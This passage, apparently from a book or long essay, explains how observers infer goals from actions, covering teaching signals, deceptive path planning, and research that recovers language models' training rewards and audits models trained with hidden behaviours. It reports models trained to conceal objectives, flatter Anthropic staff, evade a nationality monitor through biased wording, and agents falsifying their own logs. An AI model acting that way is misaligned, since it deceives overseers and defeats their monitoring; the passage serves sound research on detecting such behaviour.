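| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour would infer from this that a paperclip is worth about 0.25 to her, and would make only staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is her best choice whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert working alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

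Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot. The best pair of strategies requires the human and the robot to agree on a plan beforehand, which is seldom possible with real users. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind. In their solutions the human teaches, and the robot achieves more for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

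### Lessons nobody meant to give

An observer who expects teaching can read too much into ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that has to infer from someone's route whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker uses the grass half the time and the pavement the other half. A robot that starts with even odds and sees her on the pavement should think it 33 percent likely that the grass is allowed. Someone trying to teach the robot would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes she is teaching will conclude that it is forbidden, even if she was only walking to work.

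The opposite mistake can also do harm. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose people want the wide shape 20 percent of the time, and the robot starts with that estimate. When the person puts a block at the side, a robot that takes the action literally raises its estimate for the wide shape only to 33 percent. It therefore puts the next block on top, and the person has no way to get the wide shape built.

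A robot that expects signals would reason that someone who wanted the tall shape would have made that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. The table gives the chance of building the right shape for each combination.

| | Person just builds | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes actions literally | 80% | 80% |
| Robot expects signals | 60% | 100% |

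The figure is 60 percent because half the people who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that wrongly expects signals never does better than a literal robot, whichever kind of person the literal robot works with. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals at least lets the person achieve any goal. Their guarantee covers only games in which every goal has its own signal, signalling doesn't lower the payoff, and the person almost always chooses the right signal.

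Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of robot on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the teaching model fit only 70 percent of those people better than the ordinary model did. In simulations with this mixture, the robot that expected teaching was less accurate, at 90 percent, but still beat the literal robot, so there must be other reasons too.

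Milli and Dragan prove that one model of people's behaviour can predict actions more accurately than another and still be worse at inferring goals. This can happen when it is better at predicting actions whose meaning is already clear but worse at predicting ambiguous ones.

### A hat on a chair

The receptionist's phone suggested that he would soon be back, whether or not he meant to tell anyone. But a hat left on a chair to save the seat works only if other people realise why it is there. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) collects examples of such messages, including an ironing board in a parking space and a rope a few inches above some grass.

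Anyone can step over a rope that low, so it makes a poor barrier. Someone who wanted to stop people physically would have built a fence. The rope makes more sense as a request, because it is just enough of a nuisance for people to notice it and wonder why it is there.

Lopez-Brau's model has an enforcer, who places an object, and a decider, who chooses how to respond. The simplest decider considers only the effort of getting past the object, while a more sophisticated one also considers what the enforcer wanted. His experiments examined whether people are more likely to see a message in an object that takes effort to get past, and whether they interpret an easily passed obstacle as a request to keep out. He repeated the obstacle experiment with the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, and also studied how an object's meaning becomes a convention. Drivers may have memorised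 what a traffic cone means, but most would have to infer the meaning of an ironing board, because few have learned a rule about one.

### Acting for an audience

An actor reverses the observer's task, starting with what the audience should infer and choosing movements that lead to that inference. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this by searching for movements that would lead an inverse planner to the intended inference. To depict a helpful character, for example, the program looks for an animation in which the inferred probability that the character is helping stays high throughout.

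One test of this used cartoons of a robot and a piece of cheese in a kitchen. When the robot did what was best for a helpful robot, only 6 percent of responses from the 98 viewers described it as helping. It often had no need to do anything, so it looked indifferent. When the program chose movements for their effect on the audience, the figure rose to 73 percent. For a robot that was hindering the cheese, the share of responses describing it as hindering rose from 29 to 62 percent. The program also had to keep the characters looking rational, since people infer little about the goals of someone who seems to move at random.

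The same method can create a false impression. Chandra and colleagues made a jointed figure pull a light box up a hill as if it were heavy. When 35 people compared pairs of animations, they judged this box heavier than an equally light one 96 percent of the time, and heavier than a box five times its weight 69 percent of the time.

### Hiding a goal and suggesting a false one

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) consider a convoy taking an important person to one of five places while an assassin's controller watches. The convoy can hide its real destination by keeping several places equally plausible, which they call dissimulation, or by making a false destination look more likely than the real one, which they call simulation. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) compares simulation to telling a lie and dissimulation to a lie of omission.

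Their observer compares each goal's distance from the traveller's current position with its distance from the start, and considers the goal whose distance has fallen the most to be the most probable. In the grid with the two cafés, both are six moves from the start, so the observer favours whichever is now nearer. If the walker wants to reach A and conceal that goal, the last deceptive point is the last square at which A does not look more likely than B.

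| Route to A | Moves | What the observer thinks on the way up | Distance to A at the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| left 2, up 4 | 6 | A is more likely | 6 |
| up 4, left 2 | 6 | A and B are equally likely | 2 |
| right 1, up 4, left 3 | 8 | B is more likely | 2 |

Going straight up hides her goal for four moves without lengthening her route, because it is one of the 15 shortest paths to A. Even the complete route would not show that she had been hiding anything. Suggesting that her goal is B takes two extra moves, which someone who later reviewed the whole route could notice. No route can deceive this observer once she is less than two moves from A, because every square that close is nearer to A than to B.

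These calculations assume the observer takes her movements at face value. If she always goes up the right-hand side to reach A, an observer who sees her often will learn that this route means A. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses this problem, which earlier work avoided by considering only single encounters.

### Changing the setting

Someone who controls a setting can make goals easier to recognise. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how to change a setting so that anyone acting in it reveals their goal as early as possible. They measure how hard recognition is by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of moves an agent can make along an optimal path to its goal without revealing which goal it is pursuing.

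In the café grid, this number is 4, because a shortest path to either café can begin with the same four moves straight up. If the owner puts a wall directly above the starting square, anyone taking a shortest path must begin by going left for A or right for B, so the number falls to 0. Both cafés are still six moves away, so the wall doesn't lengthen an honest walker's route.

A walker willing to waste two moves can still start to the right and double back to A, so the wall prevents only concealment that requires no extra moves. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren and colleagues therefore extend the method to agents who leave the best path, deliberately or naively.

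### What is harder to fake

An action is good evidence of a goal if people without that goal would seldom take it, even to deceive. Suppose a walker wants either café A or café B, and everyone who wants B starts to the right and walks to its door. If half the people who want A would take one step to the right as a bluff, that step only doubles the odds of B. A bluffer who walks all the way to B's door before going to A needs ten moves instead of six. If only 2 percent of the people who want A would do that, seeing the walker at B's door multiplies the odds of B by 50. But a longer route is a weak safeguard against deception when a great deal is at stake, since a convoy would drive an extra ten miles to avoid an assassin.

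More traces make deception harder if the deceiver must deal with each one separately. Suppose a burglar hiding a visit has a 90 percent chance of removing any given trace. The chance of removing them all is 59 percent with five traces and 12 percent with twenty. These figures no longer apply if one action can destroy every trace, such as setting fire to the house. Similarly, every movement of the figure pulling the box came from the same calculation, so a hundred frames of convincing effort were not a hundred independent signs of weight.

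A set of scales under the box would have exposed the pretence, because the figure could change how it moved but not what the box weighed. Records that the maker cannot alter are valuable for the same reason, though they don't show whether the maker was performing. A security camera would accurately record the walker's bluff towards B. A camera she did not know about would provide better evidence, since she would have had no reason to bluff for it. The least reliable record is one the maker writes, such as an AI agent's log of its own actions.

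## What do an AI system's outputs show about its goals?

An AI agent that writes a misleading log may be trying to hide something, or its training may have rewarded logs that look tidy. A system's own goals, if it has any, may differ from what its developers trained it to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares training with evolution. Animals can be described as having the goal of passing on their genes, but they look for food and run from predators without thinking about genes. Similarly, a language model can produce the outputs its training rewarded without having the reward in mind.

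The question about training is easier to study, because researchers can train a model themselves and check whether an algorithm or another person can work out what they rewarded.

### Recovering a training reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second network, the reward model, to score outputs based on people's preferences, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Even the developers may not know exactly which features of an output raise its score.

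In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether maximum margin IRL could recover a reward of this kind. They trained two small language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they knew what IRL should recover.

The algorithm compares pairs of responses to the same prompt, a non-toxic one from the trained model and a toxic one from the model before this training. It takes the list of numbers h with which the original model represents each response internally, and calculates a weighted sum:

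R(response) = w · h(response) + b

It then adjusts w and b so that the trained model's responses score higher by a wide margin. Pairs in the wrong order count more heavily than pairs in the right order.

Joselowitz and colleagues used the recovered rewards to classify 500 sentences, half of them toxic. They report 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one, although their abstract gives the best figure as 85 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the classifier that had supplied the original reward, so each must classify some sentences differently, and neither is an exact copy of the original.

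The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train language models. With the smaller model, the chance of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent under the original reward. With the larger model, it fell only from 23.7 to 22.3 percent, but the original reward also reduced it only slightly, to 22.2 percent.

Many different rewards fitted the data. The algorithm produced 60 of them over 60 rounds of training, and Joselowitz and colleagues highlight eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some gave toxic sentences heavy penalties, while others gave non-toxic ones large bonuses. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know which reward the original developer used.

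The experimenters also knew what they were looking for and chose pairs that differed in toxicity, so the algorithm had little chance of discovering whether the training also rewarded something else, such as flattery.

### More than one possible reward

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, focuses the algorithm on pairs that the recovered reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. It reports that this recovers rewards better than earlier IRL methods do, again on toxicity.

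In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian IRL to give every set of reward weights a probability, treating each pair of responses as a Boltzmann-rational choice. They split the pairs into five batches and used the result from each as the prior for the next. The range of plausible weights narrowed every time. When they trained a language model on the average reward after one batch, it avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. With the averages from later batches, toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward, and the responses stayed fluent and relevant.

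Bou and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also tried the method on helpfulness, where the recovered reward ordered about 73 percent of pairs correctly and a larger model hardly improved on that. A narrower range of weights means the data increasingly favour one answer, but that answer can still be wrong if the features leave out something the training rewarded.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, avoid having to guess in advance what the training rewarded. Their program, Obj-Disco, examines responses from several stages of a model's training, together with their reward scores. It builds up a list of objectives in plain language, such as "conciseness", each with a weight:

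1. It finds prompts for which the current list explains the reward scores badly.
2. It asks a language model to describe how the responses to those prompts changed during training.
3. It picks the description that would most reduce the error.
4. It has other language models score responses using only that description, to check that the words have a clear meaning. It also checks that the scores follow a regular trend over the course of training.

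Chen and colleagues report that the finished lists captured more than 90 percent of the behaviour of popular open-source reward models. In one case study, they used Obj-Disco to find that safety training had also made a model more likely to discuss illegal acts. The method requires the reward scores and copies of the model saved during training, which outsiders seldom have. It is therefore most useful to developers who want to know what their reward model rewards.

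*IR³* (2026) uses IRL to recover a model's reward, then examines the reward's internal features to find those that encourage the model to exploit flaws in its training. It says researchers have rarely used IRL to audit language models after RLHF.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Auditors can also investigate a finished model directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it, and contrasts this with a game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat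 the audit once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models to audit. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each into four copies of Meta's Llama 3.3. Two of the four learned from example conversations, and the other two from documents describing tests in which a model had shown the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess, and for half of them this training also penalised confessions directly.

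The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The table gives the average success rate with some of the tools the researchers provided.

| What the investigator could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal state meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
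| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus replies with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus passages of ordinary text that the model continued | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another language model supplied a wide variety of prompts. When the investigator had to come up with its own prompts, these techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that technique was available.

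Unusual prompts can expose hidden behaviour that ordinary chat is likely to miss. Some of the models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. An investigator who only chats with such a model would have to claim to work at Anthropic to see this, and Claude, as the investigator, seldom did. But when the models had to write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. Claude followed this up and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models without the direct penalty for confessing.

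The three most successful tools use only outputs. Tools for examining the models' internal workings helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent on the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had not been directly penalised for confessing, and lowered it slightly on models that had been penalised. Outputs can therefore reveal a good deal about training to someone who knows how to elicit them. But for penalised models that had learned from conversations, success averaged 22 percent across all the tools, and none beat chat by more than about two percentage points.

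The investigator also misread good evidence. One model became peppier as a conversation went on, and the transcript summaries described this plainly, but the investigator took it for flattery. A more capable investigator might do better, but these models were trained narrowly in one behaviour, which may make them easier to audit than models that develop unwanted behaviour as a side effect of broader training.

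### Does the system have goals of its own?

An audit can show that a model has learned to flatter people without showing that it wants to please anyone. Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dog that whines at the door, goes out and plays in the garden. It may have wanted its owner to believe that it needed the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit.

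The same doubt applies to a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded, but the model may have been planning to evade the monitor or may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

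Beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so someone who knows two of them can often predict the third. Biologists can be fairly sure that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals are harder to infer because researchers are often unsure about its beliefs as well, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. If a chatbot tells a customer that a closed shop is open, it may want to help but have the wrong opening hours, or it may know the hours and want to mislead.

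A language model is also harder to test than a dog. Changing the description of a situation can change what the model believes, but it can also lead the model to play a character. And a chatbot only produces text. If a man says a safe is empty and then tries to break into it, his actions suggest that he was lying. If a chatbot describes the safe as empty in one conversation and full in another, an observer has no obvious reason to treat either statement as its real belief.

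AI agents that use software and carry out tasks provide more evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. But investigators of a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face inferred a motive from agents' records, some of which the agents had falsified.

Smith and colleagues defend attributing beliefs and goals to a language model wherever this helps predict its behaviour. They take this approach, the intentional stance, from Dennett. For example, a programmer may notice that a model "thinks" she is using one program when she is using another. She corrects this in her next prompt and gets code that works. On this view, she was right to attribute the belief because doing so helped her see what to change, and she does not need to find the belief stored inside the model.

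The attribution need not be exact either. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Similarly, several descriptions of a model's beliefs may work equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

This argument is strong when predictions are easy to check, since the programmer would soon have found out if she was wrong. It is less helpful for a model that might behave well only during tests. The goal of helping people and the goal of passing tests could predict the same answers in every test. Models with these two goals might still act differently after release, and as Bellot and colleagues' medical example showed, past behaviour may put only loose limits on what a system will do in a new setting.

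### Comparing a model's moves with its own map

Researchers would have one less unknown when inferring a model's goals if they could find out what it believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to find this out for GPT-OSS-20B, the small OpenAI model that had done well at recognising other agents' goals (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). They asked it to reach a marked square in a grid, one move at a time, and showed it the whole grid as text.

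The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid had no significant effect. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. An observer might infer that it wanted keys. The researchers suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association interfered with the goal in the prompt.

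To estimate what the model believed about a grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small network that predicts each square's contents from the language model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). The probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. Its predictions of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, but it was poor at finding walls.

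The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. If the goal is straight ahead but the map puts it ahead and to the left, a step to the left is a mistake in the real grid but a sensible move on the map. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's mistaken moves were optimal on its map. Someone who saw only the moves might have taken these mistakes as signs that the model was not pursuing the goal.

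Some of these matches are probably luck. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. The share was 88 percent in grids with few walls and 37 percent in mazes where only one route led to the goal. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map (about 87 percent against 82.5 percent), so the probe probably missed some of what the model had taken in.

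Arghal and colleagues have not established that the model uses this map to choose its moves. In preliminary tests, the model's choices changed only when they altered the activations in every layer at once. They had also given the model its goal in the prompt, so they were testing whether it pursued a known goal, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated what the same model valued as well as what it believed. They recorded 200 runs, with 3,194 decisions in all, on a grid where the model had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. They inferred the values with a simple form of maximum entropy IRL:

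P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × g(next state))

Here g is a weighted sum of the model's activations for a state, and β is 1. The formula covers only the next move, so g has to reflect everything that might follow from reaching that state.

The researchers fitted the weights twice, once for the model when it had to choose a move immediately and once for the model after it had reasoned in writing. The fitted weights predicted 29.2 percent of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four moves. The model's choices therefore fitted a consistent set of preferences better after it had reasoned, but the weights still failed to predict more than half of them. Either the model lacks steady preferences or the formula describes poorly how it chooses. This is the same ambiguity between reward function and planner that arose with Omar's umbrella.

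When Okcu and colleagues instead fitted the formula to an optimal planner's moves, the activations predicted those moves considerably better. The model's internal state therefore contained information about good moves that its choices did not always reflect.

To measure this mismatch, the researchers calculated a belief-action gap, the expected value lost when the model doesn't choose the best action for its estimated beliefs and values. Suppose the probe indicates a 75 percent chance that the agent is in square X and a 25 percent chance that it is in Y.

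| Move | Value if in X | Value if in Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Left | 1 | 4 | 1.75 |

If the model goes left, the gap is 0.5. A separate measure gives the value of knowing which square it is on. With that knowledge, the model could go up from X and left from Y, for an expected value of 3.25, so the information would be worth 1. With both measures, researchers can distinguish a choice that doesn't fit the model's beliefs from one that has a lower expected value because those beliefs are uncertain.

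The average gap across all decisions fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after, but the model's position became harder to decode. In states absent from its training data, the probe located the agent exactly 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. However, they had fitted the values to the model's own moves, so a better fit would tend to shrink the gap. A vaguer belief can also shrink it by making the moves look more alike.

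When asked directly, the model correctly reported in three cases that a wall blocked the way, but still tried to move in that direction. An observer who saw only the move would probably have concluded that the model had overlooked the wall. These cases show that a bad move need not come from a false belief, but they were hand-picked, so they can't establish how often this happens.

The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning influenced the choice by giving the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another. The model then assigned a probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 13 to 17 percent to the move it had originally made in that grid. Most of their attempts to change the move by editing the model's activations had little effect.

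This makes the written reasoning useful evidence of how the model chooses, but the text can lag behind the choice. When the researchers interrupted the model and forced it to answer, they found that its preferred move had typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where they could identify when the text committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens (words or parts of words).
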